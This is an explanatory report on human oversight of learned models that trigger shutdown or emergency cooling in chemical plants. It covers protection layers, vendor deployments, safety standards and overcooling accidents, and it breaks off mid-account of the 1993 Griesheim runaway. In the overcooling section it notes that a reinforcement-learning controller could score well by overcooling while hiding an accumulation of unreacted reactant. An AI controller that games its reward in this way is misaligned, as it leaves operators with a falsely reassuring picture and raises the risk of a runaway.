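# Human Oversight of AI-Triggered Shutdown and Cooling in Chemical Plants

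## How does a chemical plant shut itself down, and what would a learned model add?

Chemical plants often operate under pressure and use reactions that give off heat. If cooling fails, a valve sticks or someone loads the wrong material, temperature and pressure can rise until a vessel bursts or vents its contents. Plants therefore have automatic equipment that stops the process or cools it rapidly when a measurement crosses a limit engineers set in advance. The operator, who runs the process from the control room, usually learns of the action as it happens, then has to find the cause and restart the plant.

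In AI-triggered shutdown and cooling, the signal to act comes from a learned model. This is software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, or found by trial in a simulator, instead of writing it as explicit rules. The model would either join the plant's existing equipment or replace part of it, so what the operator can know about its actions, and whether they should be able to stop them, depends a good deal on that equipment.

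A trip is an automatic action that stops equipment or a whole process and brings it to a predefined state. Emergency cooling is an automatic action that removes heat much faster than normal control would, or cuts off the source of the heat. Either can go wrong in two ways. In a false trip, the system acts when there is no dangerous condition, so the plant loses product and must be restarted. In a missed trip, the system does nothing when there is a dangerous condition.

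### The protection layers

IEC 61511 is the process industry's international standard for automatic safety systems. Its first edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by controlling the process, preventing an accident or limiting the damage. Safer process design comes before protection layers, since a reactor that holds less material needs less protection.

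Normal control is the innermost layer. A control system reads the reactor temperature every second or so and moves the coolant valve to hold a target. Unless the company builds this system to the safety standard, the standard allows analysts to give it little credit for preventing accidents. They may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, goes further and advises analysts to treat a control failure as the start of an accident sequence and not to count the control system as a defence against it.

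If the temperature drifts past a first limit, an alarm sounds and the operator responds, perhaps by cutting the feed. This layer of protection depends on the alarm, the operator, and enough time for the operator to act. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. If a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, HSE lets it claim a failure rate as low as one in a hundred. The written response to a safety alarm should be simple, obvious and always the same. An alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive than the operator can read and act on, makes this layer less reliable.

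The safety instrumented system comes next. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, and it trips the process at fixed limits beyond the alarm limits. The next layer is the relief devices, which need neither electricity nor software. A relief valve opens against a spring when the pressure gets too high, and a bursting disc ruptures. Both protect the vessel by releasing its contents, which then have to be sent somewhere such as a catch tank or a flare. Emergency response is the outermost layer, and covers evacuation, firefighting and warnings to the neighbours.

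### One trip, from sensor to reset

A stirred reactor may have a high-temperature trip that acts when at least two of the three temperature transmitters in the vessel read above the limit. Engineers call this two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting.

The reactor has three transmitters because a single one can fail in either direction, reading low during a real overheating or high when nothing is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each transmitter has a 2% chance of reading low when the reactor is too hot and a 2% chance of reading high when it is not, and that the transmitters fail independently. The common arrangements then compare as follows.

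| Voting arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 2% | 2% |
| One out of two | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Two out of two | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Two out of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With two transmitters, the designer can suppress either missed trips or spurious trips only by nearly doubling the other. With three transmitters and majority voting, either error requires at least two to fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³ if each fails with probability p. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes the same majority voting for three controllers. The extra hardware costs money, and Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) advises designers to weigh the safety level they need against the rate and consequences of spurious trips.

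The logic solver, a small dedicated computer or a set of relays, counts the votes and switches off the current that holds a solenoid valve in place. The solenoid valve then vents the compressed air from the feed valve's actuator, and a spring drives the feed valve shut. A power cut or a broken air line also shuts the feed valve, so these faults cause a false trip rather than a missed one. HSE says that actuators are often the least reliable part of the chain, and warns against assuming that an ordinary control valve will shut tightly enough to isolate anything.

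The plant is now in what the standard calls its safe state. For some equipment this means closed valves and no power. Other processes are safe only while something keeps working, such as a stirrer or a coolant pump, and the designer has to specify which. Under the standard, the system should hold the safe state until somebody resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise, so the feed does not restart just because the temperature has fallen back below the limit. The operator looks for the cause, confirms that restarting is safe and resets the system by hand.

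All of this has to fit within the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry by the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Because the period starts at the fault, part of it has passed before any measurement reaches its limit. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), the speaker reads out the IEC 61511 rule that the specification must give response times that bring the process to a safe state within this period. The response time includes sensor lag, logic and valve travel.

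### Emergency cooling

Emergency cooling starts the same way, with sensors, a vote and a logic solver, but it acts on different equipment. Designers choose from three main actions and often combine them.

The simplest shutdown action is to stop the feed. In a semi-batch reactor, one reactant is in the vessel from the start and the other flows in slowly, so the feed rate limits how fast the reaction releases heat. A spring can close the feed valve, which stops new reactant from arriving. The share of fed reactant that has not yet reacted, called the accumulation, can still release its heat.

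Full jacket cooling removes heat through the wall. The reactor sits inside a jacket through which coolant flows, and in an emergency the logic shuts off any heating, opens the coolant valve completely and, on some plants, brings in a reserve water supply. The rate of heat removal is

Q = U · A · (T_reactor − T_jacket),

where A is the area of the wall and U measures how easily heat passes through it. Opening the valve mostly lowers the jacket temperature. The area stays as it was, and U drops sharply if the stirrer stops. Removal therefore grows roughly in a straight line with reactor temperature, while the heat from many reactions grows close to exponentially. Past some temperature full cooling can no longer keep up, and the result is a runaway reaction, one that makes heat faster than the plant can remove it and so keeps speeding up.

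Quenching acts directly on the reacting mixture. Valves open and a cold liquid runs into the reactor, or the reactor's contents drop into a tank of cold liquid. The liquid absorbs heat and dilutes the reactants. Some plants also inject an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. Quenching can work where the jacket is too slow, provided the vessel has room for the liquid and the liquid does not react with the contents. It usually ruins the batch, so a false trip is expensive.

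HSE separates passive actions, such as isolating a line or removing power, from active ones that need continued effort, such as emergency cooling and inhibitor injection. An active system needs water, electricity and pumps during an emergency, when the fault that caused the emergency may also have disabled them. HSE therefore treats these utilities as part of the protective system and wants a test to show that the reserves are large enough. It also prefers direct measurements, such as cooling water flow instead of a signal that the pump has stopped, and stirrer torque instead of shaft speed, because the shaft can keep turning after the blades have come off.

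### Counting failures

Engineers describe a trip's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. The standard sorts trips into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The ranges below apply to trips that are needed about once a year or less. The equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish the same ranges.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip reduces risk |
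|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in this industry, and the standard advises companies to redesign the process or add layers of protection before relying on it. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below SIL 1. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* notes that companies must still keep such systems in working order.

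The probability of failure on demand depends largely on testing. A valve that has seized open can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or the plant needs it to close. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and the company tests every T years, a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. For a valve that develops one hidden fault in fifty years and is tested yearly, this is about 0.01, and testing every two years doubles it.

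Layers combine by multiplication. Take an invented case in which reactor cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the trip fails one time in a hundred and the relief valve one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of a burst vessel is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy for sums of this kind (LOPA is layer of protection analysis, the usual name for the method), and only if the analyst follows strict rules on what counts as an independent layer.

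Multiplying the failure probabilities of two layers gives the probability that both fail only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Suppose the alarm and the trip in the example share a transmitter that reads low in 0.5% of demands. Their overall failure probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.01, but the probability that both fail together is now about 0.0055 instead of 0.001, so the vessel bursts more than five times as often as the multiplication predicted. Three transmitters from one supplier, all coated by the same deposit, would invalidate the voting table for the same reason.

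### The operator and the stop button

On an ordinary shift, the operator watches trends on screens, adjusts targets, starts and checks the steps of a batch, responds to alarms and talks by radio to colleagues on the plant. Much of this work keeps the process away from its limits, so the safety system rarely has to act. The operator also deals with equipment that is out of service. A technician who tests a transmitter may need a bypass, which temporarily switches off a protective function. HSE expects the company to authorise, record and review each bypass.

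Operators have a stop button for emergencies. The first edition of the standard calls for a manual means, independent of the logic solver (the safety computer), of operating the final valves and switches, unless the plant's own safety specification provides otherwise. An operator who distrusts the automatic system, or knows something it does not measure, can therefore shut the plant down even if the logic solver has failed.

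The button lets the operator start a trip but not cancel one. This is easy to defend for a conventional trip, because the limit lies beyond normal operation and two separate transmitters have confirmed that the process has crossed it. The case for letting the operator cancel is stronger when the trigger is less certain than two temperature readings.

### What a learned model would add

Three kinds of learned model matter for shutdown and cooling. One detects or predicts an upset. Engineers train it on records of past operation, using either examples of both normal and disturbed batches or normal batches alone, in which case it flags departures from the normal pattern. It typically outputs a score, such as an estimated chance that the temperature will pass the trip limit within ten minutes. The company chooses a threshold for the score and connects the result to an alarm, a coolant valve or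 a trip. Such a model might act earlier in the process safety time, before any single measurement reaches its limit.

A learned controller moves the valves itself. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries valve movements in a simulator, a formula scores the outcomes, and training shifts the program towards movements that score well. After many thousands of simulated runs, the program can use current measurements to set valve positions every few seconds. It may start heavy cooling in the same way it makes any other adjustment, with no separate event to alert the operator, who may then find it hard to tell an emergency response from ordinary control.

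A language-model adviser reads the alarm list, the recent trends and the written procedures, then describes a likely cause and a suggested step in words. No valve moves unless the operator acts, so the adviser's mistakes affect the process through the operator's decisions. Any figure for operator reliability, such as HSE's one failure in ten, would have to account for those mistakes.

Where a company puts the model matters as much as what kind it is. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. In the second arrangement, the fixed-limit trip stays in place. A bad controller can still cause harm by driving the process towards the limit more often, which raises the first number in the multiplication above, but it cannot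 switch off the layers behind it. A learned model inside the safety function needs a demonstrated probability of failure on demand of its own. If it reads the same transmitters as the other layers, multiplying that probability by theirs is no longer valid.

Standards bodies have been wary of that second use. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 ruled out artificial intelligence in SIL 2 programmable logic solvers that companies select on their record in earlier service. HSE, in guidance written while parts of the related standard IEC 61508 were still in draft, called learning systems for direct process control novel and asked for a proper assessment of the risks. In 2024, ISO/IEC reported that mature safety standards still did not cover AI and that some forbade it.

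Sensors and valves wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. IEC 61511 separates these random failures from systematic ones, which come from a mistake in design or specification and recur whenever the same conditions return. A learned model's errors are mostly systematic. If its training data contained no batch with a failing stirrer, it may misread every such batch, and a two-out-of-three vote among copies of the model would not catch the error because all three would make it. ISO/IEC warns that training can favour common conditions over rare but critical ones, which is a problem for a device meant to recognise rare conditions. It adds that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

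For the operator, the largest change is in the trigger. A conventional trip has a reason that can be stated in one line, such as two of three temperature transmitters reading above the limit. The operator can check the same temperature on the screen and agree or disagree. A learned detector may respond to a combination of readings that are each normal alone, such as a slightly raised stirrer load, a jacket outlet warming a little faster than usual and a feed rate near the top of its range. Conventional systems can also combine measurements, for instance by comparing the heat released with the heat removed, but an engineer wrote that formula and someone can work through it in a few minutes. Nobody wrote the learned model's rule, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that it is hard to explain why such functions behave as they do.

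When a learned model shuts the feed or opens the coolant valve, the operator may check the reactor temperature and find it normal. A normal reading would be consistent with either a correct early warning or a false trip.

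## Do plants let learned models shut down or cool equipment today?

Operators in refineries and chemical plants already use learned models for advice, and at a few sites the models move valves during normal running. Yokogawa, Honeywell and Evonik have published accounts of such models, but none includes a model that can trip the process or start emergency cooling. A company could run a model with that authority without announcing it, so the published cases don't show whether any exist.

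The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) sorts its AI products by how much authority they have. Products with the least authority suggest a set point, the target value that an automatic control loop holds, and the operator decides whether to enter it. Others enter the set point themselves, and those with the most authority set the valve position directly. The list includes no products that act on protection systems, which would be a further step in authority.

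### Models that advise

Honeywell, which also makes plant control systems, began selling its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026. The software uses language models with past records and live measurements to warn operators of an upset before the alarm sounds. Honeywell (2026) named Chevron and TotalEnergies among the companies that piloted it, and reported that the software's predictions came five to ten minutes before the alarm on average. Honeywell (2025) had earlier reported an average of 12 minutes in the pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, based on five forecast events in a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residues by heating them.

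These figures come from the vendor, Honeywell, whose announcements do not include the number of false warnings or the number of upsets that occurred without a warning. Even those counts would leave some doubt, because when an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, nobody can be sure the alarm would have come. To find out, a company would have to run the model without showing its warnings to anyone, then compare them with what happened.

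Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German chemical company Evonik that makes products from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses learned models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers first built a conventional simulation from physical equations and measured material data, and checked it against plant records. They then simulated more than a million operating cases and used the results to train models that give operators recommendations in seconds. Evonik says that historical records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and that some states have never occurred. Anyone training a model to recognise emergencies has the same problem. A simulator can supply the missing cases, but their accuracy depends on how well its equations describe a plant in an emergency.

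One of the models helps operators separate 1-butene from similar molecules by distillation. It shows its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Evonik's published method has operators review the recommendations before adjusting the plant. Daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after Evonik introduced the dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may explain part of the saving. Evonik is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically, which would remove the operator's routine review unless the company chose to keep it.

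Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot of another advisory model in Singapore in April 2026, which gives staff real-time estimates of catalyst life. The pilot is open-loop, meaning the model's output goes to people and not to the valves. Imubit, an AI vendor, also markets closed-loop control to refineries. In closed-loop control, the output reaches the control system without anyone entering it. Imubit's marketing is weak evidence of how many refineries work this way.

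### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The fullest account of a learned model in direct control comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR Corporation owned the plant until April 2022, when ENEOS bought JSR's synthetic rubber business, which became ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column takes its heat from steam and from waste heat recovered elsewhere on the site. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs the column.

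Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary feedback loops and the plant's more advanced automatic control had not achieved both. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS chose this column because it did not want to replace automatic control that already worked.

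The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the Japanese government. It used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The model gained authority in steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the algorithm on it. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, puts the number of learning trials at about 30 in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.
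2. Engineers checked the model against past records, including how it would have handled earlier problems, and against live data. They also asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If they could not easily explain what the model did, or its energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months the model recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
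4. The model then moved the valves itself, within limits that engineers had written as fixed rules.

The first long test of direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The company's target was 30 days, and the run ended only because the plant was due for its annual maintenance. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification.

The operators were not entirely comfortable with the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it themselves but called to ask first. The test needed 30 unbroken days, which may also have given everyone a reason to leave the model running. Plant staff later told Yokogawa that the model's reliability was 100%.

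The model went back into service after the maintenance and ran for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. Yokogawa reported that the plant used 40% less steam with the model than it had when the level was controlled manually.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether engineers replaced the model after a maintenance shutdown, which matters for safety. In 2023 it cited as a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. In a later case study, it said that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If engineers did replace the model, the earlier test results may not apply to the new one.

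#### Protection and takeover

The company kept the column's conventional protection active, including the control system's alarms, the interlocks (fixed rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and the other safety systems. Before the model took control, the plant's technical team checked that it worked correctly with the alarm and safety systems. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

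Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa gave a similar account in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. He added that the partners had checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability, which a manager from each firm had helped write.

Operators can stop the model at any time and go back to adjusting two valves by hand through the normal control system. The company also planned in advance how staff should respond if the AI malfunctioned. Taking over is fairly easy here because the column responds slowly. If the operators used to make a correction every 15 minutes, they probably have a few minutes to notice a bad valve movement and undo it. A reactor close to a runaway reaction may not allow that much time.

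By 2026 the model had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura reported no problems with it. This is a good record for a controller, but it comes from the company and the vendor, with no independent evaluation. Four years is about 35,000 hours, too short to support a claim better than the 100,000 hours between dangerous failures that IEC 61511 allows for ordinary control. The record also cannot show how well a learned model would trip a process, because this one was never used to do that.

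Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a second large site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated models control a unit that removes acid gases with an amine solution. Yokogawa (2025) reported early results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The partners again trained the models on a simulator, introduced them in phases and connected them through the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions would still apply.

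### Shutdown: products and prototypes

The Yokkaichi model comes closest to AI-triggered cooling. It controls how much heat enters the column, so it can presumably reduce the heat when conditions change. But it does this to hold the liquid level and save steam, and the company relies on other equipment to prevent accidents.

*AI-Powered Emergency Shutdown Systems for Critical Infrastructure* (Grace, 2026) promotes software from the vendor iFactory that can shut down part or all of a plant without waiting for a person. The software learns each sensor's normal range, looks for unusual combinations of readings and estimates how soon a failure will follow. If the risk score passes a set threshold, the software can raise an alert or start a partial or full shutdown.

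Grace claims fewer false alarms than with fixed limits, and "documented results" in power grids, pipelines and water treatment. The article names no plant where the product has shut anything down and gives no measured rate of false or missed trips. Its claim that traditional shutdown systems wait for a human to notice and act is wrong for the trips in a chemical plant.

Although the article's headline suggests less caution, Grace writes, in answer to a question about failures, that every automated shutdown should need a second confirmation from either an operator or a rule-based check. Either one reduces the advertised advantage, because waiting for an operator takes time and a rule-based check can block an early warning if the measurements it uses are still normal. The software also sends its commands through the plant's existing control interface. If that interface belongs to the ordinary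 control system, a fault in that system could disable the AI shutdown when the plant needs it.

Before Yokkaichi, Yokogawa tested its algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and reported a simulation of a whole vinyl acetate plant in 2020. These research tests of control helped show that the algorithm was ready for a real column, but they are not evidence about emergency shutdown.

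### What the safety standards allow

A vendor that wanted to sell a learned model as part of a safety instrumented system would probably deal with IEC 61508 before IEC 61511. Slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for an industry event list IEC 61508 as the standard for product development (NTNU, 2024).

Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers software, and an annex grades design techniques for each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs). The annex's table on software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard grades AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1, the lowest level, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to record the reasons and agree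 them with the assessor.

The entry also covers less than many summaries suggest. Its title refers to correcting faults, whereas a learned detector would be used to identify when the process needs to stop. Engineers still tend to read the entry as the standard's general guidance on AI because they have nothing more specific. ISO/IEC noted in its 2024 technical report that the entry was under review for future editions.

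That technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design or develop safety functions. In the last case, an engineer might use a learned model of a reactor to choose a temperature limit for a conventional trip. The finished trip would contain no AI, but an error in the model could still leave the limit too high.

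ISO/IEC then sorts applications by how closely the AI is involved in safety. The illustrative examples on the right do not come from ISO/IEC.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A learned detector that trips the feed |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model that looks for drifting transmitters |
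| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can then decide automatically | A model that engineers use to write trip logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automated decision by the function | A model that suggests test cases for a diagnostic display |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The valve controller at Yokkaichi |
| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An energy-reporting model on a separate network |

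The Yokkaichi controller belongs at level C because a bad valve movement could push the column towards a trip limit. ISO/IEC's example for this level is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Honeywell's assistant probably belongs there too, since its warnings could prevent a trip or, if misleading, cause one.

The report also classifies AI by whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe enough. Some AI can be assessed with existing standards as they are, while other AI needs extra testing and design measures. If no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently, ISO/IEC offers no accepted route at any level except D. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to need the extra measures or to have no accepted route.

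At every level from A1 to C, ISO/IEC's scheme assumes that the model has finished learning before it goes into use, whereas the iFactory product continuously recalibrates what counts as normal. This could reduce false trips as equipment ages, but it could also make the software treat a slowly fouling cooling jacket as normal.

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements. ISO and IEC intend it for use with existing functional safety standards, so a company would still have to meet IEC 61511. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. Work on Part 1 formally began in May 2024. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a company designing a learned trip in 2026 could not treat it as final.

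A company that wants a learned model to shut down equipment may have an easier route. It could keep relying on a complete conventional safety system for all the risk reduction it needs, and add a model that can only trip the process earlier. ISO/IEC's level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction, as long as the AI's failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An assessor might still choose level A1, since the model would decide automatically to shut down.

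The argument for level C is strongest for missed trips. If the model failed to act, the conventional trip would still be in place, so the plant would be no less safe than before, provided nobody had relaxed the other protection layers. For false trips, the company would also have to show that an unnecessary shutdown or burst of cooling could not itself be dangerous.

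## When does cooling or shutting down make things worse?

Cooling slows a chemical reaction but leaves the unreacted material in the vessel. If more keeps flowing in, it builds up and makes the reactor more dangerous even as the temperature falls. A false trip can create a hazard in a batch that had none, and so can stopping or starting a stirrer at the wrong moment. Whether an action is safe depends on what the vessel contains when the action begins, which a temperature reading alone does not show.

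### Heat in and heat out

The temperature of a cooled reactor depends on how much heat the reaction releases and how much the jacket removes:

m · c · dT/dt = V · ΔH · r − U · A · (T − T_jacket)

The left side is the mixture's mass times its specific heat times the rate at which its temperature changes. On the right, V is the volume of the mixture, ΔH is the heat that each mole of reactant releases, and r is the reaction rate per unit volume. The last term is the heat that passes through the jacket wall. The equation leaves out the feed, which absorbs a little heat if it is colder than the mixture.

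The reaction rate follows the Arrhenius law:

r = k · Cⁿ, with k = k₀ · e^(−E/RT)

C is the concentration of the reactant, and n describes how strongly the rate depends on it. The rate constant k depends on the absolute temperature T, the gas constant R, a fixed factor k₀ and the activation energy E. A reaction with a higher activation energy speeds up more sharply as it warms.

BG RCI's *Exotherme chemische Reaktionen* (2014), a guide from the German chemical industry's accident insurer, gives the rule of thumb that 10 K of warming doubles or triples the reaction rate. For a reaction with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol in a reactor with its jacket at 50 °C, warming the mixture from 80 °C to 90 °C increases the heat removed by a third but more than doubles the heat released at the same concentration.

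Heat release rises more and more steeply with temperature, while heat removal rises in a straight line, and their graphs typically cross twice. The reactor is stable around the lower crossing, because a small rise in temperature increases removal more than release and the mixture cools back down. Above the upper crossing, release exceeds removal, and the temperature climbs until the reactants run out or the vessel fails. A warmer jacket, a fouled wall or a more concentrated mixture brings the crossings closer together. Once they merge and disappear, release exceeds removal at every temperature and the jacket can no longer control the reaction.

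Larger reactors also have less cooling surface relative to their volume. In an example from BG RCI, a one-litre laboratory reactor has 46 square metres of cooling surface per cubic metre of contents, while a 6.4 cubic metre plant reactor has 2.3. The plant reactor's jacket can remove 225 kW. Feeding the reactant over three hours releases 221 kW, just within that limit, but feeding it over 100 minutes releases 384 kW. The laboratory reactor needs heating during the same three-hour feed. A model trained on data from small equipment would therefore learn a cooling margin that the full-size reactor does not have.

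A runaway usually starts slowly, so early detection can leave time to respond, but its final stage is too fast for anyone to intervene. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* describes a time of no return, after which even restoring cooling cannot save the reactor.

### Cooling with the feed running

The calculations from here on use an invented semi-batch reactor. It runs at 80 °C, with one reactant already in the vessel and the other flowing in over five hours. If the full charge reacted without cooling, the mixture would warm by 150 K, an increase engineers call the adiabatic temperature rise. The activation energy is 80 kJ/mol.

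In the example, the accumulation, or unreacted reactant, is 10% of the full charge through most of a normal feed. Using the full charge as the base lets figures from different moments be compared directly. Once the feed is complete, the accumulation equals the share of fed reactant that has not yet reacted.

If cooling fails and the feed stops, the highest temperature the main reaction can then reach is

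T_worst = T + accumulation × adiabatic temperature rise = 80 + 0.10 × 150 = 95 °C.

Suppose that a learned model wrongly detects an upset 1 hour 40 minutes into the feed. It cools the reactor to 60 °C but leaves the feed running at the same rate. The rate constant falls to about a fifth of its value at 80 °C. If the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted reactant, the accumulation reaches 40% by the end of the feed. The worst-case temperature is now 60 + 0.40 × 150 = 120 °C.

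| Illustrative batch | Temperature | Accumulation | Worst case if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 80 °C | 10% | 95 °C |
| Cooled, feed stopped at the same time | 60 °C | 10% | 75 °C |
| Cooled, feed left running to the end | 60 °C | 40% | 120 °C |
| The same overcooled batch, warmed back up | 80 °C | 40% | 140 °C |

The feed must therefore stop before the cooling starts, or together with it. With the feed off, the model's false trip lowers the worst case by 20 K and costs some time. With the feed on, the same cooling raises it by 25 K. (A part-filled vessel has less material to absorb the heat, so the worst cases early in a feed would be somewhat higher than these.)

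The operator would see little sign of the problem. At the end of the overcooled feed, the reactor is 20 K below its target, releases about a fifth less heat than usual, and is further from its high-temperature trip. A controller trained to keep the temperature down might score well for overcooling. The danger would show up in training only if the simulated cooling sometimes failed afterwards.

Warming the batch back up is dangerous as well. At 80 °C, with 40% of the charge unreacted, the reaction releases heat four times as fast as in normal running, and the jacket may not remove it fast enough. If steam brings the mixture to 80 °C before much of the reactant has reacted, the temperature could reach 140 °C in the worst case.

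The operator would have less time to act at 120 °C than at 95 °C, but how dangerous 120 °C would be depends on the chemistry. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride* describes a widely used classification, by the safety specialist Francis Stoessel, that compares the worst-case temperature with the solvent's boiling point and with the highest temperature that avoids decomposition. A mild reaction can be more dangerous than a more energetic one if its mixture decomposes at a low temperature. The company also has to leave a margin, because decomposition has no sharp starting point. BG RCI explains that the measured onset depends on the heating rate and the instrument's sensitivity.

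A British dye factory lost a reactor in much this way in 1996. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) safety bulletin *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018) describes a process that staff had run for hundreds of batches without trouble. They fed nitrosylsulfuric acid by hand over about five hours, at 30 to 40 °C. In this batch the mixture overheated to almost 50 °C, so they stopped the feed, cooled the reactor to 25 °C, below the usual range, and then resumed feeding. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature. The reactor exploded and threw its top about 150 metres. Nobody was hurt, and AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* puts the loss at £2 million.

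The staff were right to stop the feed and cool the reactor, but wrong to restart the feed while the reactor was still too cold. About 30% of the acid is thought to have accumulated during the cold period, although according to later studies and simulations, this might not have been enough to cause the runaway (AIChE, 2018). Other reactions, including decomposition, can add heat once a mixture gets hot.

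When a reactor holds two liquids that do not dissolve in each other, a smaller cooling error may be enough to make it unsafe. *Thermally safe operation of a cooled semi-batch reactor* found that even slight overcooling can let reactants build up in their own liquid, which can then lead to overheating.

*How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* (Gustin, 2001) recommends two temperature interlocks for a phenolic resin process. The high-temperature interlock stops the feed and applies full cooling. The low-temperature interlock stops the feed when the mixture gets too cold to react properly. A restriction in the feed line also limits how fast reactant can enter. The same fixed rules could constrain a learned model, so that any command for heavy cooling also shuts the feed valve, a pairing that follows from the heat balance.

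### The stirrer at Griesheim

On 22 February 1993, a reactor at Hoechst's Griesheim works in Frankfurt ran away after a technician switched on its stirrer. The plant was making o-nitroanisole by feeding caustic soda, dissolved in methanol, into a 36 cubic metre vessel of o-chloronitrobenzene and methanol. Staff had stopped the stirrer and opened the manhole to check the liquid level, and did not restart the stirrer before the feed began.

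The caustic soda flowed in for about five hours without mixing properly. A normal batch needed cooling during this step, but this one needed steam to stay at 80 °C. The temperature looked right only because the steam was supplying the heat that the reaction should have released.

Staff then took a sample, which looked wrong. According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, the foreman ordered the reactor cooled. The technician who carried out the order noticed that the stirrer was off and immediately started it. The unreacted materials mixed, the pressure rose from 9 to 16 bar and the safety valves opened.

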